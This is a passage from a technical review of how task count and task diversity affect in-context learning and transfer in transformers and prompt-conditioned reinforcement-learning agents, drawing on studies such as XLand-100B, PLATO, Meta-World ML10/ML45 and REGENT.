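- It roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 inputs to about 65,000 with 32. This is slow growth, since the number of stored tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially.
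- A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.
- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

The last two results suggest that a network is more likely to learn the rule when it can't easily memorise the training tasks. A larger model may therefore need more tasks before it stops memorising them.

### The range of tasks as well as the number

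A large number of tasks may still cover only a small part of the task space. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) considered the number of tasks separately from the range they span. They also used regression, with ten inputs and the weight vector scaled to length 1, so each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space. The training tasks all lay within a chosen angle of one fixed direction, and an angle of 180 degrees covered every direction.

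When the training angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well on new tasks within the training range and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well in every direction. The transition moved to about 135 degrees when the examples were noisy or when the network had to classify inputs instead of predicting numbers. Changing the number of layers or inputs did not move it.

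Picking the nearest stored task cannot explain the networks' success above the transition. With a training angle of 120 degrees, a test task at 175 degrees is 55 degrees from the nearest training task. Using that task's weights would give an average squared error of 2 − 2cos 55°, or about 0.85, but the networks' error was much lower.

However, a range of 120 degrees covers more of the task space than the two-thirds it might suggest. In ten dimensions, about 94 per cent of all directions lie within 120 degrees of a given one. In three dimensions, where the transition occurred at about the same angle, the share is 75 per cent. The networks therefore extended their rule to the rest of a space that their training tasks had mostly covered.

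Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks with different combinations of angle and task count, from 4 tasks to 2,048. The results form a phase diagram with three regions:

| Training tasks | New tasks within the range | New tasks outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Poor | Poor |
| Many, over a narrow range | Good | Poor |
| Many, over a wide range | Good | Good |

The two kinds of diversity interact. A few tasks spread over a wide range gave poor results even within that range, which suggests that the tasks also have to be close enough together.

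The middle region has an advantage when prompts are short. Networks trained on a narrow range of tasks predicted new tasks in that range better than ordinary least squares did, because they had learned which tasks were likely and needed less evidence. A developer whose robot will only face a narrow family of tasks may prefer this specialisation.

Even training on a wide range of tasks does not prepare a model for every kind of new task. Goddard and colleagues cite studies in which transformers failed when the test tasks were orthogonal to all the training tasks, or when the relation between inputs and outputs took a new form.

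### Inside the network

Small transformers, at least, use different circuits to store training tasks and to generalise to new ones. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer networks on sequences in which each symbol is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous symbol. Each task, called a chain, has its own table of these probabilities.

In networks that store chains, the first layer encodes pairs of neighbouring symbols. The second layer averages these encodings over the whole sequence into a summary that identifies the chain, much like a task vector. The rest of the network uses the summary to retrieve that chain's probabilities from its weights.

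Networks that generalise use an *induction head*, in which the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and identifies which symbols followed them. If B followed A in three of four earlier cases, the network predicts B after A with a probability of about 0.75. This works for any chain because the probabilities come from the prompt rather than the weights.

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of training chains. The lower one depends on which circuit forms first. The induction head takes about the same amount of training to form however many chains there are, while the circuit that stores the chains takes longer as their number grows. Below this threshold, the storing circuit forms first and the network never generalises well. The upper threshold appears to depend on capacity, since above it the network continues to generalise and can no longer encode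 the chains reliably.

Between the thresholds, the network first generalises and later loses the ability, because storing the chains still lowers the training loss. Near the upper threshold, this period of good transfer becomes about four times as long each time the remaining distance halves.

Longer training can therefore destroy transfer while the training loss keeps improving, so deciding when to stop requires testing on held-out tasks. Raventós and colleagues saw a similar pattern below their threshold, where networks approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it.

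### Task counts in decision problems

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, give figures for small decision problems, each with nine states, four actions, and random rewards and transitions. They trained a one-layer transformer to imitate a standard learning algorithm that improves a policy in small updates. The transformer received the last 20 steps and the policy's current parameters, and learned to output the parameters that the algorithm's next update would produce.

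They then froze the transformer and used it to improve policies on 100 unseen tasks. The table gives the average returns for two teachers. Actor-critic adjusts a policy and a value estimate together, while SARSA learns only the values of actions:

| Training tasks | Actor-critic | SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Teacher itself | 0.39 | 0.42 |

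With 5,000 training tasks, the transformer matched the actor-critic teacher and nearly matched SARSA. It had learned a rule that applied well beyond them. The transformer trained on SARSA also solved a small grid with a cliff in the middle, although it had trained only on random problems. It reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, the same as SARSA, while the best possible policy needed 4.50.

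The figures do not show a threshold. They also do not isolate the effect of task diversity, because every task added the same amount of training, so the transformer with 5,000 tasks trained 50 times as long as the one with 100. Liang and Lai compared the learned weights with those that reproduce the teacher exactly. For actor-critic, the similarity of one important block of weights rose from 0.57 with 100 tasks to 1.00 with 5,000. The return with 100 tasks was therefore probably low because the transformer had partly learned the teacher's rule rather than memorised the training tasks. Training also used new interaction data throughout, not a fixed dataset.

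More tasks did not help a network that could not represent the rule. Liang and Lai's main results use a simplified form of attention. With softmax attention, the usual kind in transformers, and SARSA as the teacher, the return never exceeded 0.14, whether the network trained on 100 tasks or 5,000. More tasks also helped little when the prompt lacked a precomputed quantity that the actor-critic update needs. The return levelled off at 0.31 and was still only 0.32 with 15,000 tasks.

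### Nearly 29,000 tasks in a fixed dataset

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test with recorded data in *XLand-100B*. Their dataset contains about 100 billion transitions from 28,876 tasks and took 50,000 GPU hours to collect. For comparison, they count 527 tasks in Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations. The XLand-100B tasks are grid puzzles with up to nine hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when the agent puts them side by side.

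Algorithm Distillation, which imitates an agent that is still learning, improved its return from about 0.28 to about 0.4 over 500 episodes on 1,024 unseen tasks. The recorded agents averaged about 0.9 by the end of their own training. A dataset of 10,000 simpler tasks gave a similar result, but improvement was slower.

A task count close to the regression threshold did not produce good transfer here. Algorithm Distillation also did poorly on the more complex training tasks, so the reason may not be a lack of tasks. A network that has not learned its training tasks has neither memorised them nor found the rule behind them. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer failed even on the simplest puzzles, and Nikulin and colleagues attribute this to the agent seeing only part of the grid.

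By contrast, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer had reached unseen goals in Dark Room after training on only 80 tasks. Dark Room has 100 possible goals, one for each cell, so most unseen goals were next to one seen in training. The number of training tasks needed depends on the size and complexity of the task family.

### Gains from a handful of tasks

Hidaoui and colleagues found large gains with far fewer tasks. They trained teams of agents on recordings of between one task and the full training set, then tested them on the same unseen tasks each time. The last column gives the best score on unseen tasks relative to training on a single task, averaged over three learning methods:

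| Environment | Training tasks, full set | Unseen tasks | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots (RWARE) | 8 | 12 | 5.4 times |
| Combat (SMAX) | 5 | 7 | 3.2 times |
| Joining points on a grid (Connector) | 10 | 11 | 2.9 times |
| Foraging (LBF) | 5 | 4 | 1.3 times |

Five to ten tasks are too few for the kind of transition seen in regression. A simpler explanation is that a policy trained on one warehouse learns behaviours that work only there, and training on a few more layouts is enough to remove many of them. The agents could also infer much of the task from their observations, so they did not need to learn a general way of using a prompt.

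Performance on unseen tasks generally rose with the number of training tasks and then levelled off. Hidaoui and colleagues attribute the plateau to the size of the network. In the warehouse, increasing it from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters improved results on both training and unseen tasks. The later tasks may also have added little that was new. In Connector, the similarity between training and test tasks, measured roughly by grid size and agent density, stopped rising early as tasks were added.

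### What counts as a distinct task

By the formal definition, every target speed is a separate task for the running robot. A developer could create 2,000 tasks by spacing target speeds evenly between 1.1 and 3.0. Neighbouring targets would differ by less than 0.001, and so would their rewards at each step. The dataset would have many tasks over a narrow range, with no examples of hurdles or running backwards.

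Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid world called Banyan to vary different kinds of diversity separately. The agent combines objects to make a requested one, and tasks can differ in three ways:

- The layout determines where the walls and objects are.
- The object assignment determines which objects the recipe uses.
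- The recipe structure determines which intermediate objects the agent must make, and in what order.

The agents trained online, first on one set of tasks and then on another, so gaps in a fixed dataset's coverage did not affect these results. More diversity of any of the three kinds brought the agents' initial success on the second set closer to the level they had reached on the first. However, only more recipe structures clearly helped them retain the first set after training on the second. Seth and colleagues explain that an agent can use the same order of steps in a new layout or with new objects, whereas each recipe structure needs its own order.

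Each six-stage recipe comes with simpler tasks that are parts of it, so n recipe structures produce 6n tasks. Seth and colleagues usefully count these as n, because the longest recipe determines the rest. A robot dataset has a similar overlap if it lists "open the drawer", "put the cup in the drawer" and "open the drawer and put the cup in" as three tasks.

Agents that kept learning did worse when their training tasks were more diverse. After ten successive sets of tasks, agents that trained on 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures per set had a success rate of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for those that trained on 256 of each. This matters less for a prompt-conditioned policy, whose weights don't change during use, but it could affect developers who repeatedly retrain one on new tasks.

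### Why more recordings are not a substitute

If every run in a dataset has a target speed of 2, the network can fit the data without using its prompt, and another 10,000 such runs would not change that. Adding a few runs with a target speed of 3 would make the prompt useful.

With a million training runs at only ten target speeds, the network would need its prompt, but storing ten behaviours would still fit the data best. More runs at those speeds would make the ten behaviours more accurate without showing the network what to do at an eleventh. In regression, extra data from the same tasks made the networks rely more on storing, and in the warehouse, five times as many recordings brought little gain on unseen tasks.

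A fair test of task count would keep the total amount of data fixed. XLand-100B allows this because it contains 32 learning histories for each task. Nikulin and colleagues suggest comparing a model trained on one history from each of about 30,000 tasks with a model trained on all 32 histories from each of about 900. They do not report such a comparison.

How training samples tasks also matters, as it apparently did for Zero-WAM. When Hidaoui and colleagues filled each batch from one randomly chosen task instead of drawing evenly from all tasks, scores on unseen warehouse tasks fell by an average of 37 per cent for the two value-based methods. Each task still had the same weight over the whole of training, so the drop came from not mixing tasks within each update.

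## Tasks beyond the training range

No dataset contains every task. A user may want the running robot to go faster than it does in any recording, or want a robot arm to pull a lever when it has only been recorded opening doors.

### How far returns fall

Jeong and colleagues measured the loss on out-of-range tasks in eight families of simulated robots. Each family had 20 training tasks and ten test tasks well outside the region they covered. The table gives average returns for six families, first on the training tasks and then on the out-of-range ones. FOCAL trains its encoder to keep the training datasets apart, CSRO also penalises information about the data collector, and PLATO is the paper's own method:

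| Family | Offline PEARL | FOCAL | CSRO | ER-TRL | PLATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Dir | 183 → −31 | 589 → 68 | 547 → −17 | 605 → 67 | 617 → 139 |
| Cheetah-Vel | −73 → −230 | −69 → −199 | −68 → −188 | −64 → −201 | −61 → −179 |
| Hopper-Friction | 517 → 366 | 526 → 334 | 584 → 358 | 521 → 357 | 526 → 369 |
| Humanoid-Dir | 688 → 687 | 550 → 499 | 632 → 624 | 529 → 457 | 858 → 806 |
| Walker-Friction | 416 → 347 | 333 → 287 | 386 → 361 | 493 → 454 | 682 → 649 |
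| Walker-Mass | 298 → 321 | 270 → 340 | 311 → 315 | 373 → 366 | 507 → 401 |

In Ant-Dir, where a four-legged robot has to run in a given direction, FOCAL and CSRO lost almost all of their return. Training covered the rear half of the circle, and the test directions were 54 to 90 degrees from the nearest training direction. Prompt-DT kept a high return in its own Ant-Dir extrapolation test, where the gaps were only about 29 to 50 degrees. The wider gaps may explain part of the difference in results, though the methods and datasets also differ.

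In other families the drop is small or absent, sometimes because of the reward. The robot in Humanoid-Dir earns 5 points per step for staying upright and only 0.25 times its speed in the target direction. If it walks at speed 1 in the opposite direction, it earns just 0.5 points per step less than if it walked at that speed in the target direction. In the walker and hopper families, every task is to move forwards and only the body's mass or the ground's friction changes, so a policy that inferred the wrong mass could still move forwards.

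Returns on different tasks are also not strictly comparable, since some tasks are easier than others. For Ant-Dir, Jeong and colleagues compared CSRO with agents trained separately on each task. CSRO's returns were lower by an average of 26 per cent on the training tasks and 91 per cent on the out-of-range tasks, so differences in task difficulty alone do not explain its collapse outside the training range.

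### The gap between encoder and policy

Jeong and colleagues attribute the loss to the mismatch mentioned in the first section, in which the encoder places a new task outside the region of the training vectors, where the policy has never trained. A better encoder does not solve this problem, and one that packs the training vectors more tightly may leave the new vector even further outside.

The measured vectors partly support this account. On average, out-of-range vectors were further from the centre of the training vectors than the training vectors were, by 24 per cent in Cheetah-Vel, 19 per cent in Ant-Goal and 8 per cent in Ant-Dir. In Walker-Mass, where returns hardly fell, they were 13 per cent closer. Within Ant-Dir, however, distance from the centre did not predict which tasks were hard for CSRO (rank correlation −0.02).

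An unfamiliar vector is probably not the only obstacle. MerPO, an earlier method, updates its weights on recorded data from each test task, but its score in Ant-Dir still fell from 678 on the training tasks to 70 on the out-of-range ones.

### Practising on imagined tasks

PLATO keeps CSRO's encoder and gives the policy practice with vectors outside the training region. After a warm-up period, each round of training has five steps:

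1. Encode a batch of training tasks and find the centre of their vectors.
2. Push each vector z away from the centre, to z + α·σ·(d/d̄)²·n. Here d is its distance from the centre, d̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances, n is the outward direction, and α sets the strength of the push.
3. Start from a recorded state and imagine the next two to five steps of a task with the pushed vector. Ten learned models, each trained on a different random sample of the data, predict the change in state and the reward. Their average prediction supplies the next state.
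4. Measure the variance u of the ten predictions, and give the imagined step a weight of 1/(1 + λu), where λ sets the degree of caution.
5. Update the policy on recorded steps as usual and on imagined steps according to their weights. Update the critic on recorded steps only.

Suppose the mean distance is 1, the standard deviation is 0.2 and α is 1.5. A vector at distance 0.8 moves to 0.99, while one at distance 1.2 moves to 1.63, so the tasks at the edge move furthest. If the vectors for running speeds lay in order along a line, pushing the vector for speed 3 outward would give a vector for a speed above 3. At test time the robot uses only the encoder and the policy, so PLATO needs no more computation than CSRO.

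The critic has to score imagined actions for vectors it has never trained on, so what the policy learns from those actions is limited by how well the critic extrapolates. Jeong and colleagues tried training the critic on imagined steps as well, which worsened results in all six families they tested, particularly those with varying dynamics. They attribute this to errors in the learned models entering the value estimates.

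It is unclear why the discount for disagreement helps. Removing the weights lowered returns in all six families. But for out-of-range speeds in Cheetah-Vel, the trained models' average disagreement was 0.0032 and λ was 2.5. This gives a weight of 0.99, which is almost no discount. Disagreement may be much larger earlier in training, or in the imagined steps themselves. It is at least a better guide to difficulty than distance is, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in Ant-Dir.

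PLATO had the highest average out-of-range return in all eight families, but part of that lead has little to do with extrapolation. In Humanoid-Dir, it beat the best of the five earlier methods by 119 points on the out-of-range tasks, but it already led by 170 on the training tasks. Ant-Dir gives clearer evidence of extrapolation, because PLATO's lead grew from 12 points on the training tasks to 71 on the out-of-range ones. Its return in Ant-Dir still fell from 617 on the training tasks to 139 out of range. In Cheetah-Vel, its out-of-range lead over CSRO was nine points, less than the variation between training runs.

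Jeong and colleagues also tested an arm that had to reach points just outside its training region. PLATO succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts and FOCAL in 43 per cent, with large variation between runs. No method succeeded in more than 10 per cent of attempts at the corners of the box, which are almost twice as far from the centre as the training region extends.

### When new tasks do not lie outward

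Pushing vectors outward helps only if new tasks lie in that direction. Replacing the outward push with a random one lowered returns in five of the six task families tested, but raised them in Humanoid-Dir.

To see what happens when the assumption that new tasks lie farther out is false, Jeong and colleagues trained the four-legged robot to reach goals in an outer ring and tested it on goals closer in. A random push did better than an outward one, and PLATO did about as well as CSRO, which has no push. Disagreement between the models could not have revealed the problem, because it rises outward from the training vectors but stays flat inward. An engineer therefore has to know in advance where the new tasks are likely to lie.

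Jeong and colleagues argue that new tasks usually lie beyond the training range, as when a household robot has to lift something heavier than any object in its data. They treat tasks of a new kind as outside the method's scope.

### New combinations of familiar rules

A task may be new because it combines parts that appeared only separately in training. *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested such combinations with a world model, which predicts the result of an action instead of choosing one. Its prompt is a set of up to 256 transitions, each with an image, an action and the next image. The transitions come from random actions in the new environment, and the model's weights stay fixed.

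The main environment is a 17 × 17 grid with hidden movement rules. One rule turns every command clockwise by 90 degrees, so that "up" moves the agent right. Another adds a wind that pushes the agent one cell south. When both rules apply, "up" moves the agent diagonally, one cell right and one cell down. The model trained on nine single rules, including ordinary movement, and was tested on ten unseen pairs of rules. It predicted the agent's next position correctly 31.6 per cent of the time with no context and 69.3 per cent of the time with 256 transitions as context.

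Changing the context shows what information the model uses. The last column of the table gives the success rate when a planner used the predictions to reach a goal:

| Context | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Same rules, same layout | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Same rules, different layout | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Different rule, same layout | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Actions reassigned among the records | 40.2% | 7.4% |
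| One record repeated | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Transitions from another layout helped prediction as much as transitions from the same layout, as long as the rules matched. Transitions with the wrong rule made prediction worse than having no transitions. The model evidently uses the link between actions and their results, not the appearance of the scene.

The planner samples 128 sequences of four actions and uses the model to predict the outcome of each. A separate network estimates how far each predicted outcome is from an image of the goal. The planner then samples new sequences similar to the best 16 and repeats this process. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again. Unlike in a prompt-conditioned policy, the context describes only the dynamics, and the search chooses the action. A policy trained by cloning might not combine the same rules as well.

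In a separate study, Yan and colleagues removed one rule at a time from a larger training set:

| Rule left out of training | Correct, no context | Correct, 256 transitions | Goals reached, 256 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands turned by 90 degrees | 33.9% | 98.9% | 65.1% |
| Moves of two cells | 48.6% | 87.8% | 8.9% |
| Moves of three cells | 48.9% | 67.3% | 4.2% |
| Gate that blocks sideways moves in even rows | 66.8% | 87.3% | 30.7% |

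The model did much better on moves within the range of trained lengths (two cells, after training on one and three) than on moves beyond it (three cells, after training on one and two).

The gate's overall score is misleading, because accuracy on moves the gate should have blocked fell from 52.6 to 0.4 per cent as the context grew from nothing to 256 transitions. These moves made up about 12 per cent of the test, so a model that ignored the gate and made no other mistakes would score about 87.6 per cent. The rise to 87.3 per cent therefore shows that the model had learned ordinary movement but not the rule under test. The training set included gates on odd rows and on columns, and the context contained about 30 examples of blocked moves if it resembled the test questions.

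The same approach gave some control outside the training range in a simulator where actions push a mass. Training used forces two and three times the normal strength, in both the normal and reversed directions, and the tests used four times the normal strength. With 256 transitions, the rate of reaching the goal rose from 10.4 to 53.1 per cent in the normal direction and from 21.9 to 47.9 per cent in the reversed direction.

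More pretraining did not always help with new combinations. On the grid, 256 transitions improved goal-reaching by up to 45.9 percentage points, but this gain fell to 26.6 points at the largest training budget. The decline remained when the planner received the true distances to the goal, so the distance estimates did not cause it. In five of six further training runs, late training increased prediction error on unseen pairs while reducing it on the training rules. Longer training also eliminated transfer in some of the small networks in the previous section.

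### Meta-World's held-out tasks

Meta-World is a collection of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), its ML10 benchmark has 10 training tasks and its ML45 benchmark has 45, and each tests a method on five held-out tasks. The score is the mean success rate.

The ML10 test tasks are closing a door, opening a drawer, pulling a lever, placing an object on a shelf and sweeping an object into a hole. *METTA* (2026) explains that in ML10 and ML45, by convention, the policy can see the goal's position. The policy mainly has to infer what kind of task it faces and how to perform it. In Meta-World's ML1 benchmark, by contrast, the kind of task is known and the goal is hidden.

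Prompt-DT did well at reaching unseen points with this arm, but Xu and colleagues report that it failed on ML10, with or without returns-to-go, even when prompted with segments of expert demonstrations. They give no figures, but call for better prompts and algorithms for complex tasks made of several parts.

Fine-tuning does not make ML10 easy. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) tested MAML, which learns starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new task. It succeeded in 21.0 per cent of attempts on the training tasks and 13.2 per cent on the test tasks:

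| Test task | Success | Related training task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a door | 42% | Opening a door | 80% |
| Sweeping into a hole | 20% | Sweeping | 25% |
| Opening a drawer | 4% | Closing a drawer | 55% |
| Placing on a shelf | 0% | – | – |
| Pulling a lever | 0% | – | – |

The paper concludes that transfer is strongest between tasks with a similar mechanical structure. Sharing an object is not enough. For example, a robot can close a drawer by pushing it, but has to get hold of the handle to open it. Poor performance on the training tasks also limits how much can transfer.

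### New games from demonstrations

A year after Prompt-DT failed on ML10, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, reported transfer to entirely new games. They trained transformers on expert recordings from 12 Procgen games and tested them on four others. The games share only their set of actions. For example, the player eats smaller fish in Bigfish, a training game, but jumps between ledges and avoids bombs in Ninja, a test game. A second experiment used 12 training tasks and four test tasks from MiniHack, a collection of dungeon puzzles.

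A Decision Transformer trains on one episode at a time. The important change Raparthy and colleagues made was to join several expert episodes from the same level into one training sequence and train the network to predict every action. An earlier episode usually shows what to do in a similar state, so the network predicts better if it uses that episode. Since there were many levels, memorising them all was difficult.

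A smaller test used two transformers trained on one kind of MiniHack task, one on single episodes and the other on joined episodes. Given a demonstration of a different task, a labyrinth, the first averaged a return of −0.32 and the second 0.78.

The demonstrations at test time came from the same level the policy had to play, so the policy did not have to infer the game's general rules. If the game always responded the same way, copying the recorded actions would be enough. The game therefore sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which pushed the player off the demonstrated path.

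A simple program that looked up the current state in the demonstration and copied the action taken there did worse than the transformer on the new MiniHack tasks. In Plunder, one of the new Procgen games, the two performed about equally well. The transformer's advantage was that it could handle states close to those in the demonstration but not among them. Training on games with the same random repetitions improved this ability, even in tests without them.

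Raparthy and colleagues examined failures on eight unseen MiniHack tasks by measuring how often the policy chose the demonstrated action in states from the demonstration:

| Tasks | Copies the demonstration | Return | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, Memento-F2 | Often | High | The policy uses its prompt |
| MazeWalk-15, MazeWalk-45 | Rarely | High | A smaller MazeWalk was in training |
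| River-Narrow, Memento-F4 | Often | Low | A small mistake cannot be undone |
| Lava-Crossing, Hide-N-Seek-Big | Rarely | Low | The task is too unlike training |

The policy succeeds on MazeWalk, but this is not evidence that it learns from the prompt. On River-Narrow, it follows the prompt well but still fails, because one slip can lead to a state from which it cannot recover. A longer demonstration of the correct route would not show it how to undo the slip.

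More training tasks helped up to about eight, and more levels helped up to about 30,000. Raparthy and colleagues suspect that further levels added too little variety. Larger networks made better use of a demonstration, though this gain also plateaued, and were little better without one.

### Generalist agents and ML45

DeepMind's Gato (2022) is a single transformer trained on several hundred tasks. Its input was too short to hold enough of a demonstration, so its developers fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each held-out task. Fine-tuning remains common. *Goal-Oriented Skill Abstraction for Offline Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on recorded data from ML45's 45 training tasks and then fine-tunes on the other five: picking an object from a bin, closing a box, locking a door, unlocking a door and inserting the hand into a hole.

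*REGENT* (2024) returned to prompting, with an agent that retrieves relevant steps from a few demonstrations of the new task and gives them to a transformer along with the current state. It outperformed other generalist agents in unseen environments, even after those agents had been fine-tuned on demonstrations from the same environments. A much simpler agent, which finds the most similar demonstrated state and repeats the action taken there, also matched or beat the earlier generalist agents, so an agent given demonstrations can score highly largely by copying them well.

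REGENT scores much higher than Vintix on ML45. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the demonstrator, the *Vintix* paper reports 0.67 for REGENT and 0.01 for Vintix at picking from a bin, and 0.93 and −0.04 at closing a box.

Vintix II, which has no separate retrieval step, overtook REGENT on the five held-out tasks when given the equivalent of 25 demonstrations. The two agents are scored relative to different demonstrators, and Polubarov and colleagues point out that Vintix II's were at least as good as REGENT's, which makes a high score harder to reach. A larger prompt helped on these tasks, but Vintix II's prompt can hold only about 40 demonstrations.

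ML45 remains very difficult without demonstrations. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an agent that infers the task from its own experience. Some versions kept improving for 25 episodes on the 45 training tasks, but success on the five held-out tasks stayed near zero however much the agent varied its guesses about the task. Polubarov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adaptation on ML45 was considered unrealistic without additional information.

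These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and Guo, whose policy usually succeeded at three of the same tasks even without a prompt.

Retrieval has limits too. REGENT has difficulty with new robot bodies and with long tasks, where a demonstration contains many more steps to search.
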